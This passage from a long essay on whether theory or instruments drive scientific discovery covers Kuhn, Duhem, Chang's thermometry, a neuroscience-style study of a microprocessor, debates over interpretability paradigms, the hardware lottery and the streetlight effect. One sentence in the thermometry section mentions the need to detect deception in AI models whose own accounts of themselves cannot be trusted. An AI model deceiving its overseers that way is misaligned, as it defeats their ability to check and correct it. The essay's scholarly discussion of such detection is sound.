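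The 1992 paper is compatible with entity realism, since Hacking had claimed only that electrons were real, never that theories were true. It is harder to reconcile with his argument about microscopes. If people throw out preparations that don't show the expected structure, or keep altering a new instrument until its pictures resemble those from the old one, the two instruments will agree whether or not the structure exists. A microscopist who believed in mesosomes could easily have dismissed a cell without them as badly preserved. Skaer's comparison is convincing partly because he was hoping for the opposite result, and because nobody had designed the fluorescence microscope to show dense bodies.

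## The view that theory must come first

Hacking treated the long mutual adjustment of instruments and theories as a reason for caution. Kuhn had described much the same process thirty years earlier, but he thought science needed it, because scientists without a theory to guide the adjustment mostly get numbers they can't use. On the theory-first view, scientists need ideas to know what instrument to build, what its readings mean, and which readings are strange enough to pursue. If that is right, theory usually has to come before the instrument, contrary to the claim that instruments drive discovery, and nobody can trust an instrument before having a theory of what it shows.

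### Paradigm, anomaly and crisis

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn uses "paradigm" for an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a group of scientists accepts as the model for its further work. He compares it to a court decision that later judges apply to new cases. A new paradigm solves only a few problems, and most scientists spend their careers extending it to others. Kuhn calls this work normal science. Scientists measure the quantities that matter under the paradigm, compare its predictions with nature, and work out numbers it left open, such as the strength of gravity. They are not looking for new kinds of phenomena.

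Scientists working within a paradigm still make unexpected discoveries, which begin as anomalies, or results that the paradigm gave them no reason to expect. In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with cathode rays when a coated screen some distance from his shielded apparatus began to glow. He spent seven weeks investigating and found that X-rays were the cause. At least one other physicist had already seen such a glow without discovering X-rays. Many European laboratories had the same equipment, so others must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. Kuhn concludes that only someone who knows precisely what ought to happen can see an anomaly.

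The equipment wasn't enough by itself. But no accepted theory had predicted X-rays, and Röntgen had a firm expectation about when screens glow, which is much less than people usually mean by a theory. The discovery of X-rays therefore supports only a weak version of the theory-first view.

Oxygen is a better case for this view. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested a new gas by mixing it with a fixed amount of nitric oxide and measuring what remained. The new gas left about as much as ordinary air does, so both took it for a kind of air. When Priestley later used four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing remained. Lavoisier later recognised the gas as a separate substance, but Priestley never did. Kuhn attributes the difference to their theories. Lavoisier had decided by 1772, before he worked on the gas, that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory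 of burning, while Priestley believed in it all his life.

When anomalies resist every attempt to remove them, scientists may lose confidence in the paradigm. Kuhn calls this a crisis, and it ends when they accept a new paradigm. During a crisis, scientists typically produce many versions of the old theory. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of phlogiston as there were chemists studying gases, and one explanation for why metals gain weight when they burn was that phlogiston had negative weight. But instruments played a large part in this crisis. Kuhn himself says that chemists noticed the weight gain more often partly because they were using the balance more, and that air pumps had helped make the study of gases possible.

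### Why measurement seldom leads to a new law

Kuhn made a narrower argument in "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" (1961). He thought scientists usually go from law to measurement, whereas textbooks suggest that they measure things, notice a regularity and write it down as a law. He wrote that the road from law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction." Andrich (1998), in *Theory precedes measurement*, quotes this passage to criticize social scientists who build models to fit whatever data they have.

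Charles Coulomb's work on electricity shows why it is so hard to get from measurements to a theory. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple pattern. Coulomb thought of electricity as a fluid whose particles act on one another at a distance, so he built an apparatus to measure the force between two small charges. He found that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. That pattern would have been very hard to see between larger objects, whose parts lie at many different distances from one another.

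John Dalton's atomic theory helped chemists in a similar way. Carbon forms two gases with oxygen, one of them 57% oxygen by weight and the other 73%, and these percentages show no obvious pattern. But with 12 grams of carbon, the first gas contains 16 grams of oxygen and the second contains 32, exactly twice as much. A chemist who believes that whole atoms combine knows to compare the gases this way, and to look for an impurity if the ratio comes out as 1.9. Before Dalton, the measurements disagreed, and Kuhn called their later improvement a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, points out that Kuhn was describing one of the great achievements of science, not a flaw in it.

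Chemists couldn't get every number they wanted, even though this method sounds as if it could confirm anything. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the weights of all atoms are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Many chemists liked the idea, but measurements of chlorine kept giving about 35.5 times the weight of hydrogen.

Kuhn also joked about a "fifth law of thermodynamics," that no experiment gives quite the expected number, so scientists must decide what counts as reasonable agreement. The standard varies widely. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, report his examples of agreement to the first six or eight digits in measurements of wavelengths, but often only to within a factor of ten in theoretical work on the brightness of stars. Most discrepancies disappear when scientists check the equipment or the calculation more carefully, and the few that remain can become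 anomalies.

The physicist Raymond Birge faced this problem in 1929, when he compared measurements of the speed of light. Albert Michelson's rotating mirror gave 299,796 kilometres a second, with an error of 4. A method based on the ratio between two electrical units gave 299,710, with an error of 30, so the gap was nearly three times the larger error. Birge reworked the electrical data with better corrections and got 299,790. The modern value is 299,792. He had compared one instrument with another, as Hacking would recommend, but the comparison depended on theory, because the ratio of the units equals the speed of light only if James Clerk Maxwell was right that light is an electromagnetic wave.

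These examples concern measurement, and Bloor notes that Kuhn considered theory a precondition of measurement but not of all experiments. Volta's battery is consistent with Kuhn's view, since chemists could run a current through everything they had without measuring anything precisely. Citing Kuhn to show that all research begins with theory therefore overstates his claim.

### Theory-laden observation

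Duhem gave the classic example of theory-laden observation in 1906. A visitor to a laboratory watches a physicist follow a spot of light along a scale, asks what he is doing, and learns that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor saw the same spot of light but couldn't have reported the result, because inferring the resistance from the spot's movement takes a good deal of electrical theory.

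Norwood Russell Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He argued that an astronomer who thinks the Sun moves and one who thinks the Earth moves see different things at dawn. Kuhn supported this kind of claim with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who gave people brief glimpses of playing cards. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At first people confidently called these normal cards. With longer exposures they became uneasy, and most eventually got the cards right. But even at forty times the exposure they needed for a normal card, people misidentified more than 10% of the odd ones.

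The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Hanson's. Expectations slowed people down, which matters a lot in a laboratory, but most people eventually saw the red six without being given a new theory of cards.

Duhem's argument is harder to answer, but it's less damaging than it looks because the theory needed to read an instrument is often separate from the theory under test. Galileo relied on lenses to argue about the planets, and how lenses work doesn't depend on whether the Earth moves. The problem is serious when scientists need the same theory both to read the instrument and to predict the result.

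### Instruments built to test a theory

The best cases for the theory-first view are instruments that nobody would have built without a theory. One of Kuhn's examples is George Atwood's machine, which gave the first clear demonstration of Newton's second law, almost a century after Newton published it. Two nearly equal weights hang from a string over a pulley, and the heavier one descends with acceleration

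a = g × (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where g is the acceleration of a freely falling object. With weights of 51 and 49 grams, a is a fiftieth of g, slow enough to time with a pendulum clock. Kuhn says that without Newton's theory the measurements "would have meant nothing at all."

The LIGO observatory is a much larger example. A passing gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it at right angles, so LIGO compares laser light sent along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. Theorists calculated that by the time a wave from two merging black holes reached Earth, it might change the length of an arm by about one part in 10²¹. This is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Nobody would build an instrument that sensitive without a theory of what it might detect.

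Physicists also needed the theory to interpret the results. They computed about 250,000 possible signals from general relativity and searched the data for matches. They compared the first detection with such calculations and worked out that two black holes had merged, with masses about 36 and 29 times the Sun's. But the program that first flagged the signal used none of these predicted signals. It looked for any short burst that appeared in both of LIGO's detectors, 3,000 kilometres apart. So physicists could notice the event without general relativity, although they couldn't have identified it.

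Theory also helped physicists decide which instrument to distrust. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Theorists also argued that waves as strong as those Weber reported would mean our galaxy was losing mass impossibly fast.

An instrument built to test a theory can still reveal something else. In 1725 Samuel Molyneux and James Bradley set up a telescope to look for parallax, the small yearly shift in a star's apparent position that should occur if the Earth circles the Sun. Their star did shift, but at the wrong times of year. Bradley eventually realised that the Earth's own motion changes the direction from which starlight seems to arrive, much as rain seems to slant towards someone running. Theory gave them a reason to set up the telescope and helped Bradley see that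 the shift wasn't parallax, but it didn't predict what he found.

These are chosen cases, just as Dyson's were, though Greenwald's finding that theory had guided many prize-winning methods suggests that they aren't rare.

### A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Historians can't rerun a science without its theories, but Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a similar experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They took a computer chip that engineers understand completely and studied it as if it were a brain, to see whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal how it works.

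The chip was the MOS 6502. The Apple I used it, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 main transistors, which are tiny switches. The map was accurate enough to simulate the chip running games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours," and they could record the state of every transistor at every moment.

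They also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or adds numbers accordingly. It adds with circuits called adders, which consist of simple logic gates, which in turn consist of transistors. None of the methods led to this description:

| Method | What Jonas and Kording did | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring analysis | Sorted transistors by their connections | Several "types," though the chip has only one physical type |
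| Lesions | Forced one transistor at a time to stay on | 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped just one |
| Tuning curves | Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong links for a few transistors that don't directly control brightness |
| Regional averages | Averaged the switching over areas of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings, but only by-products of the computation |
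| Granger causality | Tested whether one area's past activity improves predictions of another's | Some real influences, and some wrong or missing ones |
| Dimensionality reduction | Summarised all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing |

The lesion experiments are the most instructive. Disabling any one of certain transistors stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other games running, so a careless researcher could conclude that those transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. The result is repeatable, but the transistors perform simple operations such as addition and have nothing to do with Donkey Kong in particular.

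This is strong evidence that more data will not be enough, since Jonas and Kording had nearly all the data there could be. It is weaker evidence that theory must come first. Someone who knew that chips contain adders could have searched for them, but better theory is only one of the three remedies they suggest. The other two are improvements in method, namely experiments that isolate one computation at a time and better ways of analysing data. Jonas and Kording also recorded only the start of each game and describe their use of the methods as naive. No second team had the same data and a good theory, so we can't tell how much a theory would have helped.

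Researchers in other fields have recognised their own situation in the study. *A dynamical perspective*, a 2024 review of research on gene activity in single cells, says that biologists in that field have also learned a great deal but often still lack a satisfying account of how the genes control one another. Interpretability researchers are even closer to Jonas and Kording's position, because they too can record everything and routinely switch off part of a network to see what breaks.

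### Kuhn's terms applied to interpretability

Some of these researchers think their field has the same problem as the chip study. Tan (2024), in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, discusses mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a network's internal computations. Tan proposes three tests for a paradigm. It should have good evidence behind it, it should apply to many different cases, and later researchers should be able to build on it. Tan then scores three candidates out of five:

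| Candidate | Evidence | Generality | Use for further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| An algebraic description of the transformer, the design behind most language models | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| The linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap | 3 | 4 | 5 |

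The algebra scores best, but Tan thinks it describes models at too low a level, like answering a question about an animal's goals with a complete account of its chemistry. The linear hypothesis is hard to test, because when researchers fail to find a direction for a concept, they can't tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or their data are poor. They therefore mostly use it to explain successes afterwards.

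The scores are one person's judgement, and the first test is stricter than Kuhn's. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system was a paradigm even though it was false, and astronomers worked within it for well over a thousand years. Tan wants a *good* theory, which is reasonable, but Kuhn's history doesn't show that a field needs a correct theory before it can make progress. Five months later, in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) announced a move to more empirical work rather than to theory, because Tan was more interested in models' goals and beliefs than in their low-level mechanics.

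In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it took from neuroscience. Neuroscientists already thought that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. They also looked for whatever makes a neuron fire most, and cooled or burned parts of brains to see what changed. Sharkey thinks it is unfortunate that the field borrowed this paradigm, because neuroscientists haven't made much progress with it.

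Within this paradigm Sharkey describes two "waves." In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain interpretable structure. Their main anomaly was neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists had perhaps known about since 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition and then sparse autoencoders, an idea that also came from neuroscience. By 2025, in Sharkey's view, this wave was in crisis too. For example, researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and a larger autoencoder would split one feature into several.

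Sharkey's tentative remedy starts by defining a network's weights as the sum of many components, each of which carries out one mechanism. Researchers should then look for simple components that add up exactly to the original weights, most of which are unnecessary for any given input. For example, a network shouldn't need the component that stores the colour of the sky to answer a question about algebra. This approach puts theory first because the definition determines what the tool should search for. In June 2025 the method was not yet robust or scalable enough to show that it worked.

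The replies were friendly but raised doubts. Adam Shai agreed that researchers lack the right framework, but didn't see why splitting up weights should be so different from splitting up activations, and rewrote part of Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" to make the point. A commenter with a background in neuroscience questioned the debt to that discipline, arguing that the shared ideas mostly date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience and AI overlapped much more, and that scientists in almost every field disable things to see what happens. Another commenter cited Jonas and Kording and complained that the field had ignored years of relevant work on explaining machine-learning models.

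Others argued about the word "pre-paradigmatic." One wanted to keep it as a name for fields without a satisfactory paradigm, while Tan preferred to say that the field lacks good ones. Shai asked what difference the label should make to an ordinary researcher, and Sharkey wasn't sure that it made much. That seems right, because whether interpretability has a bad paradigm or none, its researchers have tools whose results they can't fully interpret, and they need a way to improve the tools and the theory together.

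### How thermometers and theories of heat corrected each other

Hasok Chang, whose phlogiston example troubled Hacking's argument, describes a science that managed this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). He asks how people found out that thermometers were accurate when they had no accurate thermometer to check them against. The difficulty is a circle:

1. Nobody can see temperature, so people infer it from something visible, such as the height of mercury in a tube.
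2. For this they need a law connecting the two, for example that mercury expands equally for each degree.
3. To test the law, they need to know the temperature independently of the mercury.
4. For that they need another thermometer, which raises the same problem.

A thermometer's reading depends heavily on the liquid inside it. Suppose a maker marks a tube at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the space between them into 100 equal degrees. Water expands by about 1.2% between 0 and 50 degrees on a modern scale, and by about 4.3% between 0 and 100. Ignoring the expansion of the glass, a tube filled with water will therefore read 100 × 1.2 / 4.3, or about 28, when a mercury one reads about 50, even though each liquid appears to expand evenly when measured by its own scale.

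In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water. The mixture's temperature should be halfway between the two, and mercury gave the closest reading. But this test assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted.

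Chang answers that people didn't need a secure starting point, only one that was roughly right. They began with touch, which was good enough to show that liquid in a tube rises as things get hotter. Then they used the tube to correct touch. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the liquid in the tube stands at a single level. Such tubes let people look for substances that always melt or boil at the same point, and use these points to make a numerical scale. Even these points needed correcting. De Luc found that water without dissolved air could get well above 100 degrees before it boiled, and thermometer makers learned to use the steam instead, which was steadier.

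In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers using almost no theory. He assumed only that a thing has one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type ought to agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when they contained air at different densities. These results ruled out mercury for the most precise work, though they didn't prove that air thermometers were right.

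Theory caught up soon afterwards. By 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. In an ideal engine that takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at T₂,

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If an ideal engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the temperatures it runs between are in the ratio 4 to 3. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured how much the gases' temperature changed. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, and they could use the small changes in real gases to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the theoretical scale.

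They measured those changes with ordinary thermometers, the instruments in doubt. This circularity caused little error because the corrections were small. If an air thermometer is wrong by a tenth of a degree, and an imperfect thermometer makes the calculated correction wrong by 1%, the remaining error is a thousandth of a degree. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, after the way mathematicians approach an answer by repeatedly improving a guess. To find the square root of 2, for example, they can start with 1 and keep averaging the guess with 2 divided by the guess, which gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414.

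Nobody could check a thermometer against a known true temperature, whereas a mathematician can check 1.414 as an approximation to the square root of 2 by squaring it. Chang therefore judges progress by whether later standards are more precise and consistent, cover a wider range, and reveal where earlier ones went wrong. Any thermometer could have failed Regnault's test, and the one most people used did. This is a reply to a sceptic who might say that a self-vindicating science would look much the same to the people practising it.

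People had thermometers for some two centuries before thermodynamics and were right to trust them for many purposes, so a strict theory-first view is wrong in this case. They could trust them because touch gave them a rough standard to start from. Researchers who want to detect deception in an AI model are worse off, since they can't use the model's own account of itself even as a rough standard.

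## How available tools redirect what scientists study

Electron microscopes and fixatives led microscopists to spend much of the 1960s working out what mesosomes did for bacteria, although mesosomes turned out to be artefacts. So instruments can set a field's agenda even when their results cannot be trusted. Their effect on the agenda is also easier to study than their reliability, because a change of topic leaves traces in grants and publications. Researchers have described several ways instruments redirect research, and economists have tried to measure the effect.

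### Doable problems in cancer research

In the early 1980s large numbers of American cancer researchers turned to oncogenes, normal genes changed in a way that makes cells cancerous. The National Institutes of Health spent $5.5 million on 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million on 648 in 1987. The sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed researchers, watched them work and sat in on their courses to find out why so many had turned to oncogenes.

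*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) explains scientists' choice of problems partly by the practical demands on them. A "doable problem" is one that a laboratory can tackle with the money, skills and equipment it has or can easily get, and whose answer matters to somebody, such as a funder. Young researchers needed results quickly because they had to show preliminary data to win a grant. A virologist told Fujimura that anyone who warned funders not to expect progress within five years would get no funding.

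Until the mid-1970s, cancer researchers had no way to test theories about human genes. Molecular biologists then learned to cut, copy and sequence the DNA of animal cells, but at first only specialists could do it. Separating pieces of DNA by size in a centrifuge, for example, required "golden hands," so few people tried. Electrophoresis, which uses an electric field to pull the pieces through a gel, made this routine. By 1982 biologists could buy a manual of recipes, and companies sold the enzymes by mail order. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for DNA sequencing, gave his method to a student who had never sequenced anything. Seven months later the student had correctly sequenced about 1,000 letters of DNA.

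Biologists could have used these techniques on almost any gene. The oncogene theory gave them a reason to choose particular genes and a way to interpret what they found. Fujimura calls this combination of a theory and ready-made techniques a standardised package. One researcher described his work to her as a fixed series of steps: identify a protein, clone its gene, then sequence it. "You can always find money to sequence," he said. The theory was also broad enough to suit people with different interests. A scientist who had spent years studying how radiation affects cells could send a student to learn the new techniques and then ask whether radiation altered these genes.

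Each laboratory that joined made joining more attractive to others, because more laboratories meant more jobs, more suppliers and more grant reviewers who approved of the work. Fujimura thinks that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had.

Fujimura's interviews are good evidence about researchers' motives, but she didn't study a field that got the same techniques without a unifying theory, so we can't tell how much the techniques alone changed what researchers studied. The NIH also created its oncogene category only in 1983, which gave grant applicants a reason to use the word. Relabelling existing work can't explain the whole shift, though, because NIH support for genetic manipulation in cancer research grew twelvefold between 1977 and 1987.

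Politics also contributed to the shift towards oncogenes. Reviewers had harshly criticised the National Cancer Institute's programme on cancer viruses, and oncogenes gave its scientists a way to work on human cancer instead. The institute's director also found that molecular genetics bored congressmen, but they paid attention when he told them they had cancer genes inside them. Cheap techniques made the shift possible, but they don't explain why scientists turned to oncogenes in particular.

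Researchers can also become tied to an instrument even when there is no bandwagon. Rheinberger's *Experimental Systems* quotes the biologist François Jacob, who thought that a biologist's choice of experimental system determines which questions he can ask. But a system can also lead to questions nobody had in mind. In the 1950s, trying to make proteins in test tubes led Paul Zamecnik's laboratory to transfer RNA, a molecule that links genes to proteins and later helped biologists read the genetic code.

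### Statistics and computers as theories of the mind

Tools can also affect what scientists think they are studying. In *From Tools to Theories*, Gigerenzer (1991) argues that psychologists took some of their best-known theories of the mind from their own methods of data analysis. In his account, people who use a tool every day start to see their subject in terms of it, and their colleagues accept the new theory more readily because they use the same tool.

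By 1955 more than 80% of experimental articles in leading psychology journals used statistical tests. At about the same time psychologists began to describe the mind as a statistician. They had previously thought that people hear a faint tone whenever its effect on the nerves passes a fixed threshold. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed that a listener does something like a hypothesis test. The listener judges whether a sensation came from a tone or from background noise, and demands more or less evidence depending on the cost of each kind of mistake. In the standard version of this theory, a listener's sensitivity is

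d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose one listener reports 84% of the tones but also reports a tone in 50% of the trials that contain only noise. The z values are about 1 and 0, so d′ is 1. A more cautious listener reports 50% of the tones and 16% of the noise trials, which gives 0 − (−1), also 1. The two hear equally well, but an experimenter who recorded only the hits would think that the first had better hearing. As far as Gigerenzer could tell, psychologists did not commonly collect both kinds of error until they had learned the distinction from statistics.

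Signal detection was a clear improvement, but Gigerenzer's other main example shows a tool narrowing research. Albert Michotte studied causation by showing people moving dots and asking when one seemed to push another, and Jean Piaget distinguished 17 kinds of causal thinking in children. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes by a mental version of the analysis of variance, a statistical test that about 70% of experimental articles were using by then. The test needs repeated observations, so psychologists began giving people information about how often things happened, which had played no part in Michotte's or Piaget's work. Kelley's theory was cited more than 900 times in about a decade, and research concentrated on the one kind of cause that the test can detect.

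Psychologists might have reached these theories without the statistics, so Gigerenzer looks for people who came close before the statistics caught on. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a model of perception with the same mathematics as signal detection, but he never interpreted it as a decision. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik did call the perceiver an intuitive statistician, but he had correlations in mind. Experimental psychologists associated correlations with a rival camp and rejected the idea, and one of them called correlation "an instrument of the devil." These cases are suggestive, but there is only one of each kind. Both men also worked while behaviourists, who disliked any talk of inner decisions, dominated American psychology, and that might explain their failure just as well.

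Computers followed a similar course. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, report that Simon learned to program in the summer of 1954 and later that summer began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Most psychologists took much longer to accept this view. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, the computer ran 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, and staff spent 56 of those hours on debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think the view became widely accepted only after psychologists got personal computers in the late 1970s.

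Simon liked this account but found it one-sided. He said only people who were already wondering how humans process information could have seen a computer as a model of thinking. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had independently thought of using computers to model reasoning, but they built their programs on formal logic, while Simon and his colleague Allen Newell used rules of thumb. So the same machine led to different theories, much as synchronised clocks did for Einstein and Poincaré. The account also fits the dates only loosely, since Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology*, which treated people as processors of information, came out in 1967, a decade before the Apple II.

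### The hardware lottery

In computer science, the available tools can affect which ideas seem to work. Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to show what the methods could do. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games, turned out to suit these methods very well. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two GPUs, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

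GPUs do thousands of simple operations at once, which helps only if the operations don't have to wait for one another. A standard formula, Amdahl's law, gives the gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that a chip can do in parallel, and N is the number of operations it does at once. Suppose two methods take equally long on an old processor, and a new chip does 1,000 operations at once. If 99% of the first method's work can run in parallel but only 50% of the second's can, the first will run about 91 times as fast as before and the second about twice as fast. Anyone who then compares them under the same time limit will probably conclude the first method is the better idea.

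Software can have the same effect. In the 1980s most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were well suited to logical reasoning but poorly suited to building neural networks. Hooker also suggests that capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to better track how an object's parts fit together, may have suffered because their unusual operations run poorly on GPUs.

Capsule networks might also have failed because they weren't very good, and Hooker admits it is hard to know what would have happened with other hardware. Neural networks are the more convincing case because they eventually got suitable chips and succeeded, so we know the earlier disappointment was misleading. But the data had changed as well as the chips. AlexNet learned from more than a million labelled photographs, a collection that hadn't existed a few years earlier.

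The word "lottery" fits the first round best, since nobody originally designed GPUs for AI. Later rounds are less random because researchers and manufacturers respond to the winner. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design by writing software for hardware that is not yet widely available, which helps create a market for it. But manufacturers mostly build for methods that people already use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. It also accepts that concentrating on what runs well can speed up progress, as it did after AlexNet.

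### Motion sensing after the Kinect

Somebody chose all these cases, which is also the weakness of Dyson's examples. Economists have looked for tools that arrived by accident, so they can compare researchers who were affected with similar ones who weren't.

In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 sensor that let people play video games by moving their bodies. Laboratories had been paying $10,000 to $20,000 for cameras that measure depth, then writing complicated software to clean up the images. Within about a week, a Spanish student had written a free program that connected the Kinect to an ordinary computer. Microsoft initially threatened to involve the police but soon gave up. Scientists could now record movement in three dimensions without much specialist knowledge.

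Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used publications in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014, four years either side of the launch. They matched each motion-sensing researcher with others who had previously published about as much, on a similarly wide range of topics, and with a similar number of co-authors. They then calculated

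effect = (change among motion-sensing researchers) − (change among matched researchers)

If the first group went from four topics to seven while the second went from four to five, the estimated effect would be three minus one, or two topics. The subtraction removes changes that affected both groups equally, such as a general trend toward collaboration.

After the Kinect was released, motion-sensing researchers published more, covered more varied topics and moved further from their previous work. These effects were modest for people who had already worked on motion sensing and larger for newcomers. One newcomer, who had specialised in sound, combined audio with video to detect seizures in infants. Another researcher, already an expert in computer vision, adapted that field's methods to diagnose malaria.

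The larger effect, on newcomers, is less trustworthy than the smaller one, on experienced researchers. Furman and Teodoridis define newcomers as people who began to publish on motion sensing after the launch. They had changed topic by definition, so they were bound to move further than researchers who hadn't. Newcomers also became more productive in projects unrelated to motion sensing, which the definition doesn't guarantee, but perhaps the people who took up the new device were about to become more adventurous anyway. The experienced group avoids this problem because its members qualified for it before the Kinect existed.

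It is also unclear which feature of the Kinect mattered. Furman and Teodoridis titled an earlier version of the study *The Cost of Research Tools and the Direction of Innovation*, but the published version emphasizes automation more, meaning that researchers no longer needed to write the difficult software. The price and the need for expertise fell on the same day, so the data can't separate their effects. Furman and Teodoridis suspect that price mattered more to newcomers, who wouldn't have spent $10,000 on an experiment outside their field.

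### Wider careers and narrower fields

A tool can broaden each scientist's work while narrowing the field as a whole. Imagine ten researchers who each study a different topic. A new tool arrives, and all of them start spending half their time on the same new problem. Each now has two topics instead of one, and the field has eleven instead of ten. But half of all its work is on a single topic. One common measure of concentration is the effective number of topics,

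1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is a topic's share of the work. It starts at 10, because ten topics have a tenth each. Afterwards one topic has a half and ten have a twentieth each, which gives 1 / 0.275, or about 3.6. A study of individuals would report that the tool had widened research, a study of the whole field would report that it had narrowed it, and both would be right.

The largest study of the second kind is about AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans used a language model to search 41.3 million natural science papers for those that had used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than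 research that didn't. Scientists who built on the same AI-assisted study also engaged 22% less with one another's work.

Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. That is plausible, since most of these methods learn from data. But their comparison is weaker than the Kinect one, because scientists chose whether to use AI. Ambitious people at rich universities may have adopted it first, and they would probably have had more papers and citations even without it. The contraction in topics is also small, and it could partly reflect where AI works well. Most of the papers also predate the AI agents scientists use now, which can search the literature or write code for a subject that has no large dataset.

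The Kinect and AI studies are therefore compatible, because Furman and Teodoridis measured how far individual researchers moved from their earlier work, while Hao and colleagues measured how wide a range of topics a group of papers covered. To find out whether the Kinect narrowed its field, someone would have to measure whether the newcomers ended up working on the same few applications.

### The streetlight effect

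Scientists who search where data already exist are like the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them elsewhere. Even sensible people can make a field worse off this way.

Suppose five researchers each choose one of five projects in each of three rounds, and everyone sees the results. One project is worth 100 points a round, one is worth 60, and the other three are worth 10, but nobody knows which is which. If all five researchers choose at random in the first round, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them finds the best project. If they then all work on the best project any of them has found, each can expect about 204 points over the three rounds.

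Now suppose that a public database reveals at the start which project yields 60 points. Anyone who sticks with it gets 180 points. Anyone who spends the first round on an unknown project has one chance in four of finding the best one, and can expect 172.5 points. So everyone sticks with the known project, hoping that somebody else will explore, and they all end up with less than they would have had without the database.

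Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero tested this idea with volunteers in an online game in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024). Groups shown the value of a fairly good option were 54% less likely to find the best one than groups shown no data. In research on genes and disease, they found that early data on moderately promising genes was associated with a delay of about 1.6 years in finding more valuable ones. They call the genetic evidence only suggestive, which is fair because the data weren't assigned to genes at random.

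The harm depends on what the data reveal. If the database had pointed to the best project, everyone would have gained, and if it had revealed one of the worst, they would have known to avoid it. Data are more dangerous when they reveal a project good enough that people work on it instead of looking for a better one. The danger is smaller when someone rewards exploration, because the problem arises when explorers bear the risk but everyone shares what they find.

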